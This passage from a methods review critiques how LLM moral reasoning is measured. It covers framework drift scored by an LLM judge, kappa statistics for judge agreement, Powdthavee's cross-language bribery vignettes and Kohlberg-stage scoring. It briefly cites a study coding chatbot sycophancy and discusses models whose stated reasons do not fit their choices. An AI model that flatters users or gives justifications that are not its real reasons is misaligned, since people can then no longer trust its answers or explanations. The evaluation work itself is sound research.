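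The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among the five frameworks at each step, and the framework with the most points counted as the leader. The drift rate is the number of times the leader changes divided by three, the number of transitions between steps. For example, if the leaders at the four steps are deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and utilitarianism, the leader changes twice and the drift rate is 2/3.

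| Model | Usable answers | Average drift rate | Answers with one leader throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,199 | 0.577 | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,200 | 0.567 | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,197 | 0.554 | 16.4% |

Utilitarianism had the highest average score at the third step for all three models. Huang, Kwak and An think this may be partly due to the request for "multiple perspectives".

They interpret the changes as organised deliberation, partly because of an experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios. Models that reasoned in structured steps and could use any framework gave the collection's answer 60.8% of the time. Accuracy was between 53% and 54% when they lacked the structured steps, had to keep to one framework, or both. But the single-framework results average over all five frameworks, including ones that may not have suited the scenario. The experiment therefore shows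 that imposing a framework can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model free to choose does better by switching frameworks.

### How many switches are real?

If the judge picked the leading framework at random from five equally likely ones, the leader would change in 80% of transitions, and only (1/5)³, or 0.8%, of answers would keep one leader throughout. In the observed scores, the leader changes in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions, and 16.4% to 17.8% of answers keep one leader, so the scores are not purely random.

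The fact that some frameworks are more common than others does not explain the difference. Suppose deontology leads 35% of steps, utilitarianism 30%, virtue ethics 20%, contractualism 14% and contractarianism 1%. Picking each step's leading framework at random in those proportions would still produce switches in 73% of transitions, and only 2.5% of answers would keep the same leading framework throughout.

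It is harder to rule out that the judge creates many of the switches, because the leading framework is often only slightly ahead. Its median score is 35 points, and it scores above 50 in only 8.1% of steps. The averages of 23.5 to 28.7 in the previous section are lower because each covers one framework's scores across all answers, including those where another framework led.

Huang, Kwak and An print the scores for 18 answers, which contain 72 steps. The top-scoring framework leads by five points or less in 43 of these steps, including 12 ties. In nine of the 18 answers, the drift rate depends on how the program breaks a tie. It seems to choose whichever tied framework comes first in the list. The 18 answers illustrate the two extremes, either no switches or a switch at every transition, so ties may be more or less common in the full set.

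One of the 18 answers is about someone who won't fetch chocolate from the pantry because it is Hershey's. The judge scored contractualism highest at the first and third steps but gave all five frameworks 20 points at the second. The answer is listed among those that switch frameworks at every transition, so the program must have assigned the tied step to a framework other than contractualism, which added two switches.

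A simple model shows how much the judge's errors could matter. Suppose every answer really keeps one framework throughout, but the judge names the wrong leader in 37% of steps, with each wrong framework equally likely. Two neighbouring steps then have the same leader with probability 0.63² + 0.37²/4 = 0.43, so 57% of transitions look like switches. The table compares this model and random labels with Llama's answers:

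| Changes of leader | Llama's answers | Random labels | One framework, 37% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 0.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 38.4% | 38% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 51.2% | 24% |

Errors alone could produce a distribution close to the observed one, so the drift rates by themselves cannot show that models change frameworks.

Other results suggest that many of the changes are real. When Huang, Kwak and An told models to use just one framework (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), the same judge found switches in only 6% to 11% of transitions. The judge therefore rarely reports false switches when one framework clearly dominates. But the required framework averaged 60 to 77 points in that test, so the test doesn't show how reliable the judge is when scores are close. The rise in utilitarianism at the third step is also evidence of real change, because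 it appeared in all three collections and random errors would not favour one framework at one step.

Drift may also be related to how easily a model changes its verdict. Huang, Kwak and An tried to persuade Llama and Qwen to reconsider 40 verdicts, using three kinds of argument for each. The models reported a change in 88% of attempts when the original answer had drifted and in 68% when it had kept one framework. The p-value of 0.015 was calculated as if the three attempts on each verdict were independent, so it overstates the evidence.

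The mix of frameworks probably changes between steps, but many recorded switches may reflect only small changes in close scores. A researcher could count a switch only when the new top-scoring framework is at least 10 points ahead. Scoring the same steps twice would show how often the top framework changes even when the text is the same.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

The judge scored 14,384 steps. Three graduate research assistants checked its work on 50 different items for each of three tasks. Each assistant rated 30 items per task, including 20 that all three rated.

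In the first task, the assistants divided 100 points among the frameworks, as the judge had done. The average cosine similarity between their scores and the judge's was 0.859. Like Mahajan's cosines, this figure can be high even when a person hasn't identified the leading framework. If the judge gives 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, a person who gives every framework 20 points has a cosine of 0.89 with the judge. For the drift rate, it would be more useful to know how often the person and the judge chose the same leading framework.

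The second task asked whether a change of framework was logically justified. The assistants said yes in 94.4% of 90 ratings, but the judge seems to have rated almost every switch unjustified. It scored each switch from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning unjustified, and answers without switches automatically received 1. The average over all answers was 0.185 to 0.191. Since 16% to 18% of answers had no switches, the rest must have averaged about 0.01 to 0.03. The assistants and the judge disagreed almost completely on whether the switches were justified, although Huang, Kwak and An present the assistants' ratings as support for the switches that the judge detected.

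For the third task, the assistants rated the coherence of whole answers from 0 to 100. Their average was about 81 whether answers used one framework, switched at some transitions or switched at every transition. On the 36 items that could be compared, the judge's averages for these groups were 92, 65 and 60. However, the judge had been given the framework labels for each step and instructed to give low scores to answers that switched. The assistants had to infer the frameworks from the text. They were also instructed on their rating form to give lower ratings when the framework changed, but they did not, and 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80. Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that the form may have been too crude to detect a difference.

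People could label a random 200 of the 2,400 permit answers in the sampling plan without seeing the judge's labels. If the judge's labels matched theirs on 85% of those answers, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a sample of 50. The researcher should also check the errors for each model separately, because a judge that misses diagnostic reasoning mainly in one model's answers would create a false difference between models even if its overall accuracy were high.

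## Measuring agreement on a scale from liberal philosophical to institutional reasoning

Matching human labels on 85% of answers is a much weaker result when one style makes up most of the sample than when the styles are equally common, because a judge could do well by choosing the most common style every time. Researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. In Powdthavee's study, the source of the liberal-to-diagnostic scale, the LLM judges' kappa fell below the minimum set in advance, so the main test of reasoning styles did not go ahead.

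### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is for two coders. It compares their agreement with what they would reach if each used the same mix of labels but assigned them at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 answers into "liberal philosophical" and "other", agree on 80, and each call 74 liberal. By chance, both would choose "liberal" for 0.74 × 0.74 = 54.8% of answers and "other" for 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8%. That makes p_e 0.615 and kappa 0.48. If each coder had instead called 50 answers liberal, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

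| Each coder's labels | Both "liberal" | Both "other" | Disagree | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 liberal, 26 other | 64 | 16 | 20 | 61.5% | 0.48 |
| 50 liberal, 50 other | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the first row, when one coder chooses "other", the second coder agrees on only 16 of 26 answers (62%), compared with 40 of 50 (80%) in the second row. The first pair of coders is least reliable on the rarer style, which matters to anyone looking for institutional reasoning.

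With a very uneven split, kappa can fall to zero even though the coders almost always agree. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two reviewers check 100 dilemmas that a model had rewritten. One reviewer found that all 100 rewrites had changed the intended feature, and the other accepted 98. They agreed on 98%, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was 0. Both reviewers also judged that every rewrite had kept the core conflict, which makes kappa undefined for that question because the formula divides zero by zero.

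Some researchers also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which calculates chance agreement as if every category were equally common. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations, an LLM judge and a researcher agreed on 94.7% of their codes for sycophancy (the chatbot going along with the user too readily). The ordinary kappa was 0.64 and the adjusted one was 0.90. With two categories, the adjusted kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of codes that match. It therefore only rescales percentage agreement and cannot show whether the coders recognise the rarer category.

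The verbal labels for kappa values are conventions. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* uses the widely used Landis and Koch bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa depends so heavily on how common the categories are that values from different studies can be compared only roughly.

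### More than two coders, and ordered categories

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. For each answer, the researcher calculates the share of coder pairs that agree. With three judges, this share is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if all differ. Suppose that out of 100 answers, all three judges agree on 70, two agree on 28 and all differ on 2. The average share is 0.70 + 0.28/3 = 0.793. If chance agreement is 0.60, kappa is (0.793 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.48. A value close to Powdthavee's can therefore mean that the judges are not unanimous on three answers in ten.

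Both versions treat all disagreements alike. On a five-point scale, a judge who gives a 2 where another gives a 1 counts as much against agreement as a judge who gives a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights grow with the distance between two categories, and quadratic weights with its square. Suppose two coders label 100 answers, and each puts 74 in category 1, 13 in category 2 and 13 in category 5. They agree on 80. The other 20 could all be confusions between 1 and 2, or all between 1 and 5:

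| Where the 20 disagreements lie | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between categories 1 and 2 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Between categories 1 and 5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Unweighted kappa is the same in both cases, even though the coders have trouble only with a fine distinction in the first and cannot reliably tell the two ends of the scale apart in the second.

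### Powdthavee's two studies

Powdthavee wanted to know whether languages carry traces of the institutions their speakers live with. The economist Douglass North argued that people who cannot rely on formal institutions develop informal norms to cope. If those norms leave traces in a language, a model might judge a bribe more leniently in a language whose speakers often deal with corrupt officials.

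The nine languages were Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. Powdthavee ranked the institutions associated with each language using published indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom. Scores on the corruption index, where higher means less corrupt, ran from 89 for Danish to 23 for Bengali. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. They rated how acceptable a decision was from 1 to 5 and answered each vignette repeatedly at temperature 1. Powdthavee preregistered both studies, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

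Study 1 had 15 vignettes about institutions and nine about private life, such as faking illness to avoid a friend's party. The institutional ones covered bribery, protest, whistleblowing, favouritism towards family or friends, and tax evasion. After exclusions, Powdthavee analysed 48,128 ratings and found no support for the hypothesis. Average ratings varied across languages no more on institutional vignettes than on private ones (standard deviations of 0.188 and 0.200).

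Powdthavee suspected that the wording had hidden the effect. Naming bribery or corruption might trigger a uniform response that models learn during alignment training, when developers shape their behaviour. Study 2 therefore included two versions of each institutional vignette. In the permit case, the applicant pays in both versions. In the explicit version, the review could take several months and the applicant's savings are running out. In the ambiguous version, some applications go through easily while others are delayed, and it is unclear what will happen to this one.

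| Condition | Vignettes | Versions of each per language | Ratings analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 15 | 2 | 16,178 |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 1 | 16,194 |
| Control (private life) | 9 | 2 | 9,718 |

Ratings differed more across languages on ambiguous vignettes than on controls (p = 0.007), but the preregistered main comparison, between ambiguous and explicit vignettes, was not significant (p = 0.086). Powdthavee also checked whether ratings differed more between languages with more dissimilar institutions. For ambiguous vignettes, the correlation was 0.158 (p = 0.206) across all nine languages. It rose to 0.517 (p = 0.033) without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to drop Chinese only after seeing the data and calls the result hypothesis-generating.

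DeepSeek's ratings in Chinese are part of the argument for dropping the language. In Study 1, DeepSeek gave the institutional vignettes in Chinese an average acceptability of 2.36, compared with 2.84 for Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. It rated the Chinese control vignettes as more acceptable than those models did, at 2.12 compared with 1.79. Study 2 reproduced the first difference but not the second. Powdthavee suggests politically motivated content moderation, which would fit the pattern, but the ratings alone are not enough to identify the cause.

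Not every explicit vignette names an institutional failure. In one about hiring, a manager chooses a less qualified relative, and the text mentions only the relative's need for the job and the importance of family loyalty, which leaves little for a model to diagnose. Powdthavee notes that favouritism, which showed the weakest relationship with institutional quality, involves a social institution rather than the state. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which compared 13 models in English and Chinese, also found evidence for separating family authority from institutional authority within Moral Foundations Theory. A scale that runs only towards institutional diagnosis would not distinguish between the two.

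### Five categories, two of them named

LLM judges coded the answers on nine dimensions. The most important was "reasoning architecture", the five-category scale of styles. The methods section and the supplement name only its two ends, liberal philosophical (1) and institutionally diagnostic (5), and don't give the wording of categories 2, 3 and 4. Anyone who wants to reuse the scale would have to look for the coding prompt in the study's online repository, which holds the data and analysis code, or ask for it.

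Without those definitions, a 3 might describe an answer that mentions an institution without relying on it, or one that gives equal weight to a principle and an institutional fact. The rules-and-procedure answer to the permit question has no obvious place on the scale, so two judges could read it the same way and still give it different numbers.

Powdthavee's plan allowed one style per answer. Because many answers were mixed, the judges in Study 2 recorded a primary and a secondary style, but the analysis used only the primary one. If one judge coded an answer as primary 1 and secondary 5, and another did the reverse, the analysis would place them at opposite ends of the scale even though both recorded the same two styles.

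### Agreement below the threshold

In Study 1, Claude and GPT-4o were the judges, and their kappa for reasoning style was 0.413. In Study 2, with Gemini as a third judge, Fleiss' kappa was 0.492. Powdthavee had required at least 0.70 in both studies, so he did not run the planned test of styles in either. Under Study 2's plan, a value below 0.50 also indicated an underspecified rubric. Powdthavee describes 0.492 as near the threshold, but it is well below the required 0.70 and close only to the 0.50 cutoff.

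The improvement from 0.413 to 0.492 does not show that the third judge helped, because Study 2 also used different vignettes and a different kappa statistic, and either change can affect the result.

Across the nine dimensions of Study 1, kappa ranged from 0.008 for moral purity to 0.649 for loyalty. "Institutional embeddedness", another dimension close to the diagnostic style, reached 0.365. The purity figure is hard to interpret because few of the vignettes seem to raise the subject. If each judge found purity in 2% of answers but never in the same ones, the judges would agree on 96% of answers and have a kappa slightly below zero. Powdthavee does not report the percentages of agreement, which would show whether this happened.

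The judges also coded different sets of answers, since none of them coded its own model's:

| Answers written by | Judges in Study 1 | Judges in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Gemini |
| GPT-4o | Claude | Claude, Gemini |
| Gemini | Claude, GPT-4o | Claude, GPT-4o |
| Llama, DeepSeek, Grok | Claude, GPT-4o | Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini |

This rule is sensible, because a judge may favour its own model's way of writing. But it means that the 0.413 measures agreement on only four models' answers, excluding those of Claude and GPT-4o. In Study 2, only the answers from Llama, DeepSeek and Grok could receive three codes. Gemini also failed to return a usable code 334 times. Geijer and colleagues point out that Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of coders for every item. Powdthavee does not explain whether the 0.492 was calculated from only the three models with complete codes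 or whether the gaps were handled in some other way.

### Why 74% is too high

Powdthavee also reported results labelled as exploratory, in which liberal philosophical reasoning made up 74% of the coded answers to institutional vignettes. When the judges disagreed about an answer, it received the lowest category any of them had chosen, so an answer was coded 5 only if every judge chose 5. Powdthavee calls this majority-vote coding, but codes of 1, 5 and 5 produce a 1.

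Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose three judges label 100 answers:

| Judges who choose category 1 | Answers | Lowest code | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 36 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Two | 19 | Liberal | Liberal |
| One | 19 | Liberal | Other |
| None | 26 | Other | Other |

Of these answers, 74 count as liberal under the lowest-code rule but only 55 under a majority vote. Fleiss' kappa for "liberal" against "other" is 0.49, so a gap this large is compatible with the agreement Powdthavee reports. The real gap may be smaller, because some of the disagreements must have been among categories 2 to 5. Liberal philosophical reasoning was probably still the most common style, but the reported data don't show whether it made up three-quarters of the answers or little more than half.

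The rule also treats models unequally. Suppose each judge mistakenly gives a 1 to a fifth of diagnostic answers, independently of the others. At least one judge would make this mistake on 36% of those answers with two judges (1 − 0.8²) and on 49% with three (1 − 0.8³). Llama, DeepSeek and Grok would then look more liberal than Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini only because three judges read their answers instead of two.

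Powdthavee describes the rule as conservative because it makes institutional reasoning look rarer. But the hypothesis was that styles differ between languages, and the rule can create such differences. Suppose 60% of answers are liberal in both Danish and Swahili. One judge dissents with a 1 on 10% of the remaining Danish answers and 30% of the remaining Swahili ones, perhaps because the judges understand Swahili less well. Under the rule, 64% of the Danish answers and 72% of the Swahili ones would count as liberal.

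### Three small associations

Powdthavee used Cramér's V to measure how strongly style was related to language. V is 0 if every language has the same mix of styles and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Powdthavee predicted in the preregistration that the association would be stronger for institutional vignettes than for controls, but it was weaker (0.069 compared with 0.094). Powdthavee suggests that the dominance of liberal answers left little room for variation, but the lowest-code rule helped to produce that dominance.

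Splitting the institutional vignettes by wording gave a V of 0.105 for ambiguous vignettes and 0.059 for explicit ones. Powdthavee concludes that naming an institutional failure makes models default to one style in every language. All three associations are small. If languages differed only in their share of liberal answers, and the average share was 74%, a V of 0.105 would put a typical language about 8 percentage points from the average, and a V of 0.059 would put it about 5 points away.

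The three values also have different denominators:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if language and style were unrelated, n is the number of answers, and m is one less than the number of languages or categories, whichever is smaller. The published degrees of freedom show that the judges' final codes used four categories for ambiguous vignettes, five for explicit ones and three for controls. So m is 3, 4 and 2. Leaving m out puts the associations on a common footing:

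| Condition | Categories in use | Cramér's V | √(χ² / n) | Texts per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 4 | 0.105 | 0.181 | 15 |
| Control | 3 | 0.094 | 0.133 | 18 |
| Explicit | 5 | 0.059 | 0.118 | 30 |

The order stays the same, which counts in Powdthavee's favour. But explicit vignettes and controls now look much more alike, so there is less reason to think explicit wording suppresses variation below its usual level. The number of categories may also depend on the lowest-code rule, since a category disappears if no answer gets it after disagreements are resolved.

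Translation may also explain why languages differed more on ambiguous vignettes than on explicit ones. Explicit vignettes and controls came in two versions per language, a direct translation and a culturally adapted text, while ambiguous vignettes came only in direct translation (see the last column of the table). GPT-4o produced most of these texts. An odd phrase in one translation could push all the answers to it towards one style, and the ambiguous condition had fewer texts to average this out. If odd phrases were the only source of differences between languages, halving the number of texts would multiply √(χ² / n) by about 1.4. The observed ratio of ambiguous to explicit vignettes is 1.5, or about 1.7 after subtracting what chance would produce, so translation could account for much of the difference, though probably not all of it. Repeating the analysis with only the direct translations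 of the explicit vignettes would give both conditions 15 texts per language.

The prompts also differed. Every ambiguous vignette, but no explicit one, included the sentence "The decision carries meaningful consequences either way". The rating question named the act, such as paying the officer, in the explicit and control conditions, but asked only about "the decision described" in the ambiguous one. The reported significance levels (p < 0.001 for each association) treat repeated answers to the same text as independent, and Powdthavee does not test whether 0.105 is significantly larger than 0.059. These codes cannot establish that ambiguous wording brings out differences between languages, but the idea is worth testing again.

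### Statistics that fit the scale

Krippendorff's alpha suits this design better than Fleiss' kappa because it has a version for ordered categories and can include answers with two codes alongside answers with three. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of German hospital pharmacists, applies the ordinal version with cut-offs of 0.80 for high agreement and 0.67 for moderate agreement. For Powdthavee's data, a researcher should calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole vignettes, because answers to the same vignette tend to raise the same coding difficulties.

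An ordinal statistic will raise the agreement figure if the judges mostly confused neighbouring categories, and lower it if they often chose opposite ends of the scale. Powdthavee could calculate it from the existing codes.

A looser measure counts codes within one point of each other as agreement. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests from people in distress, reports that its judge came within one point of the first human annotator on 74% of answers for psychological grounding and 82% for relevance. But this measure does not correct for chance. If 74% of codes on a five-point scale are 1, 10% are 2 and the rest are spread over 3 to 5, two coders assigning codes at random in those proportions would be within one point about 74% of the time.

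Changing to a prevalence-adjusted kappa would not solve the problem either. If the judges coded 74% of answers as liberal and spread the rest evenly across the other four categories, a kappa of 0.492 would mean they agreed on about 78% of answers. The adjusted kappa would then be 0.72, just above Powdthavee's threshold, even though the codes were the same. The choice of statistic should therefore be preregistered.

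### Human coders

Neither study had people code the answers, so it is unclear whether the scale or the judges caused the low agreement. If two trained people also agreed at only about 0.5, the categories would need rewriting. If they agreed at 0.8, the categories would be usable and the judges would need better instructions or replacement.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges rated chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas against a human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a judge with good overall agreement can still handle one criterion badly. Comparing a judge with human raters can also show whether it errs in one direction. The judge in *PsychoSafe* rated psychological grounding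 an average of 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 points higher than the other.

Powdthavee's study would need human coders for all nine languages. Two coders per language, each labeling 100 answers, would produce 1,800 labels, far fewer than the 28,070 coded answers in the exploratory analysis. These labels would also show whether the judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

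### Merging and rewriting categories

Merging categories often raises agreement. In one condition of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models gave free-form advice on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Two people sorted a sample of the advice into five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there is no verdict. Their kappa was 0.57 with these five categories and 0.76 with only two, narrator at fault or not. An LLM classifier's agreement with the two people rose from 0.36 and 0.47 to between 0.79 and 0.90. The sample contained only 59 different responses, so these values are rough.

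The improvement came from merging the categories that people confused, such as "the narrator is at fault" and "both are". Merging other categories can lower kappa. In the earlier example, all 20 disagreements lie between categories 1 and 2, so combining those two produces perfect agreement, but combining categories 2 to 5 as "not liberal" lowers kappa from 0.52 to 0.48.

Merging categories also changes what a study can find. If Powdthavee's scale had only two categories, liberal and everything else, procedural answers would probably count as evidence of institutional reasoning. It would be better to base the two categories on the specimen codebook's question of whether the verdict would change if the institution worked differently. Coders can agree well on questions of this kind. Two raters in the Reddit study reached a kappa of 0.90 when identifying where a reasoning trace rechecked its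 own conclusion, and 0.77 when judging whether the recheck was genuine or superficial.

A researcher can instead keep all five categories and rewrite their definitions after reading the answers that caused disagreement. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) tests revised codebooks on ratings held back from the revision, and measures both the reliability of the LLM raters and their agreement with people. The comparison with people is needed because raters would also be very consistent if they followed a simple but irrelevant rule, such as giving a 5 to any answer containing the word "corrupt".

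### Reporting the disagreement

Some disagreement comes from answers that mix styles, such as one that condemns the bribe on principle but adds that the complaints office works. The secondary codes from Study 2 could show how often judges chose the same two styles in a different order.

Some disagreement between judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), judges gave identical submissions different scores even at temperature 0. Having each judge label a few hundred answers twice would measure this inconsistency. If a judge changes its label on 15% of answers, it is unlikely to agree with another judge on 95%. The same study found that agreement rose by 0.064 on Fleiss' kappa when judges received relevant context about the participants, so it is also worth checking whether missing context explains some of the disagreement.

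A study should publish the full table of codes for each pair of judges, separately for each language and each model. It should also repeat its main results under several rules for resolving disagreements. If three judges code an answer 1, 4 and 5, using the lowest code gives 1, the median gives 4 and the highest gives 5. If Powdthavee's 74% fell to 55% with the median, readers would know that the figure depended heavily on the rule. The same check would show whether the association between language and style is still strongest for ambiguous vignettes when a single low code can no longer decide an answer's category.

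## What a label shows about how the model reasoned

If two trained coders agree that an answer to the permit question is institutionally diagnostic, their agreement shows that the text fits the codebook's definition. But the sentence about the complaints office may not have influenced the model's verdict, and the model might give the same verdict if the office stopped working. The tests a researcher needs to run depend on what the labels are supposed to mean.

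### Description, prediction and process

If a label only describes the text, it is correct when trained readers who don't know which model wrote the answer choose the same category. Human coding and an agreement statistic are enough to test that.

A label can also serve as a prediction. Someone who learns that a chatbot reasons diagnostically will expect its verdicts to change with the quality of the institution. To test this, a researcher needs cases in which the styles lead to different verdicts. Suppose three models answer the permit question in two versions, one with a working complaints office and one in which complaints go unanswered (the figures are invented):

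| Model | Diagnostic answers when the office works | "She may pay" when the office works | "She may pay" when complaints go unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 58% |

Models A and B fit the prediction. Model C rarely gives diagnostic reasons, but its verdicts depend on the office almost as much as A's. If many models behaved like C, the labels would describe the answers accurately but be little help in predicting decisions.

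The most ambitious claim is that a label identifies the process that produced the verdict. To establish this, the researcher has to intervene, because a label could predict verdicts accurately even if the model were reacting to the word "unanswered" without weighing how the office performs. In a reasoning trace, for example, the researcher can change "complaints succeed" to "complaints are ignored", let the model continue from there and see whether the verdict changes. A post-hoc explanation doesn't allow this test, since the model has already given its verdict.

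Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of prompts that end in "is morally" for the model to complete. In all 14 models, the moral answer shifted when the researchers copied the output of certain attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) from one version of a pair into the other. These heads might be responding to moral content, to the evaluation of conduct in general or just to the word "morally", so the researchers presented every pair both with and without that word. Anyone looking for a diagnostic style inside a model would need similar controls, because a component that seems to track institutional performance might respond only to the word "complaints".

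Few studies test this third claim. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found none that examined whether a model actually reached its verdicts for the reasons it gave, though 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's scale

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues try to infer from labels how models reason. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. An LLM judge then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

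| Stage | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's, but the people did not answer the same questions. Kasat and colleagues took the human figures from earlier research. One source they cite is the Moral Machine, which recorded people's choices but not their reasons.

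The figures for the models are also uncertain. The percentages in the table imply an average stage of 5.1, but the paper's averages for the 13 individual models come to 5.4. The appendix reports Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all answers instead of the table's 10%. Either way, nearly all the answers are near the top of the scale.

Nobody compared the judge's labels with human ones. Kasat and colleagues tried three judges and got average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, but judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers.

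The averages changed little with the model, the prompt or the dilemma. Model averages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00. Answers to the plain question averaged 5.20 and answers to the philosopher prompt averaged 5.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (a measure of how consistent ratings are) above 0.90 for every model across the six dilemmas, and conclude that the answers to different dilemmas are "logically indistinguishable".

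A model's average stage doesn't show how much its answers vary. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 5.50 and gave only Stage 5 and Stage 6 answers, so about half were at each stage. Two answers at the same stage can also contain very different arguments, and the stage label doesn't record the difference. One Stage 5 answer might weigh a druggist's property rights against a right to life, and another might defend a patient's right to the truth.

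### When reasons and choices don't match

Kasat and colleagues also compared each justification with the action the model chose. The two were strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61. But some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4, a pattern they call "moral decoupling". The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

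The stages classify reasons, not choices, so people can make the same choice at different stages. Someone may refuse to steal because they fear prison (Stage 1) or because of a universal principle (Stage 6). A mismatch between stages is therefore less serious than a contradiction between a model's reasons and its choice, as when it writes that life matters more than property and then tells Heinz not to steal the drug. Elkins and Chun found contradictions of this kind in some of their models' answers.

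One chart in the paper's appendix is based on the assumption that breaking the rule is the principled choice and that models at higher stages will do it more often. A model that tells the doctor to be honest, citing respect for the patient's autonomy, would then seem to count as a mismatch, even though its reason supports its choice.

The dilemma had far more influence on the choices than on the stages. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's case. The trolley problem had the highest average stage (5.61) and the stolen food case the lowest (5.28), yet nearly all the models broke the rule in both. So the stage of an answer would have been little help in predicting these choices. The dilemmas may also explain some of the overall association between stage and choice, if each one tends to produce both a certain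 choice and a certain kind of reason.

### Mature language without development

Kasat and colleagues explain their results as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that alignment training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the models going through the development that normally produces such talk. During this training, people or other models rate the answers, and those that appeal to human rights and universal principles tend to get high ratings. The researchers treat the prevalence of this language as established and ventriloquism as a hypothesis, which they could confirm only with evidence from inside the models.

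Kasat and colleagues' evidence about training is mixed, and their vocabulary results fit the hypothesis better than their stage results do. Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for programming, used a sparser moral vocabulary than general-purpose models. They say its average stage was lower too, but its average in their own figures is 5.33, compared with 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size. The type of training had no significant effect on stage overall (p = 0.065).

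They also acknowledge that the scoring may be circular. The descriptions of Stages 5 and 6 closely resemble what alignment training rewards, so high scores may show only that the scale and the training favour the same language. The judges were trained in similar ways and may recognise the language more readily than the argument.

Neuman and colleagues point out that models have no childhood, which raises a more basic objection. People usually reach the higher stages late, if at all, so a Stage 6 argument is evidence of a person's history. A model that has learned from the writings of philosophers and judges can produce the same argument without that history, and this doesn't make the argument empty. Comparing small and large models doesn't show development either, because they are different systems, not one system at two ages. A philosophy lecturer would probably score at Stages 5 and 6 on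 all six dilemmas, and few people would conclude from this consistency that she wasn't really reasoning.

The problem extends beyond Kohlberg. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group on AI and moral theory, notes that most evaluations adapt tests designed for people, and that they reach different conclusions partly because they define moral competence differently. The objection removes much of the support for ventriloquism, but it doesn't show that models' reasons support their verdicts, which researchers can test only by changing the cases.

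### Performance and competence

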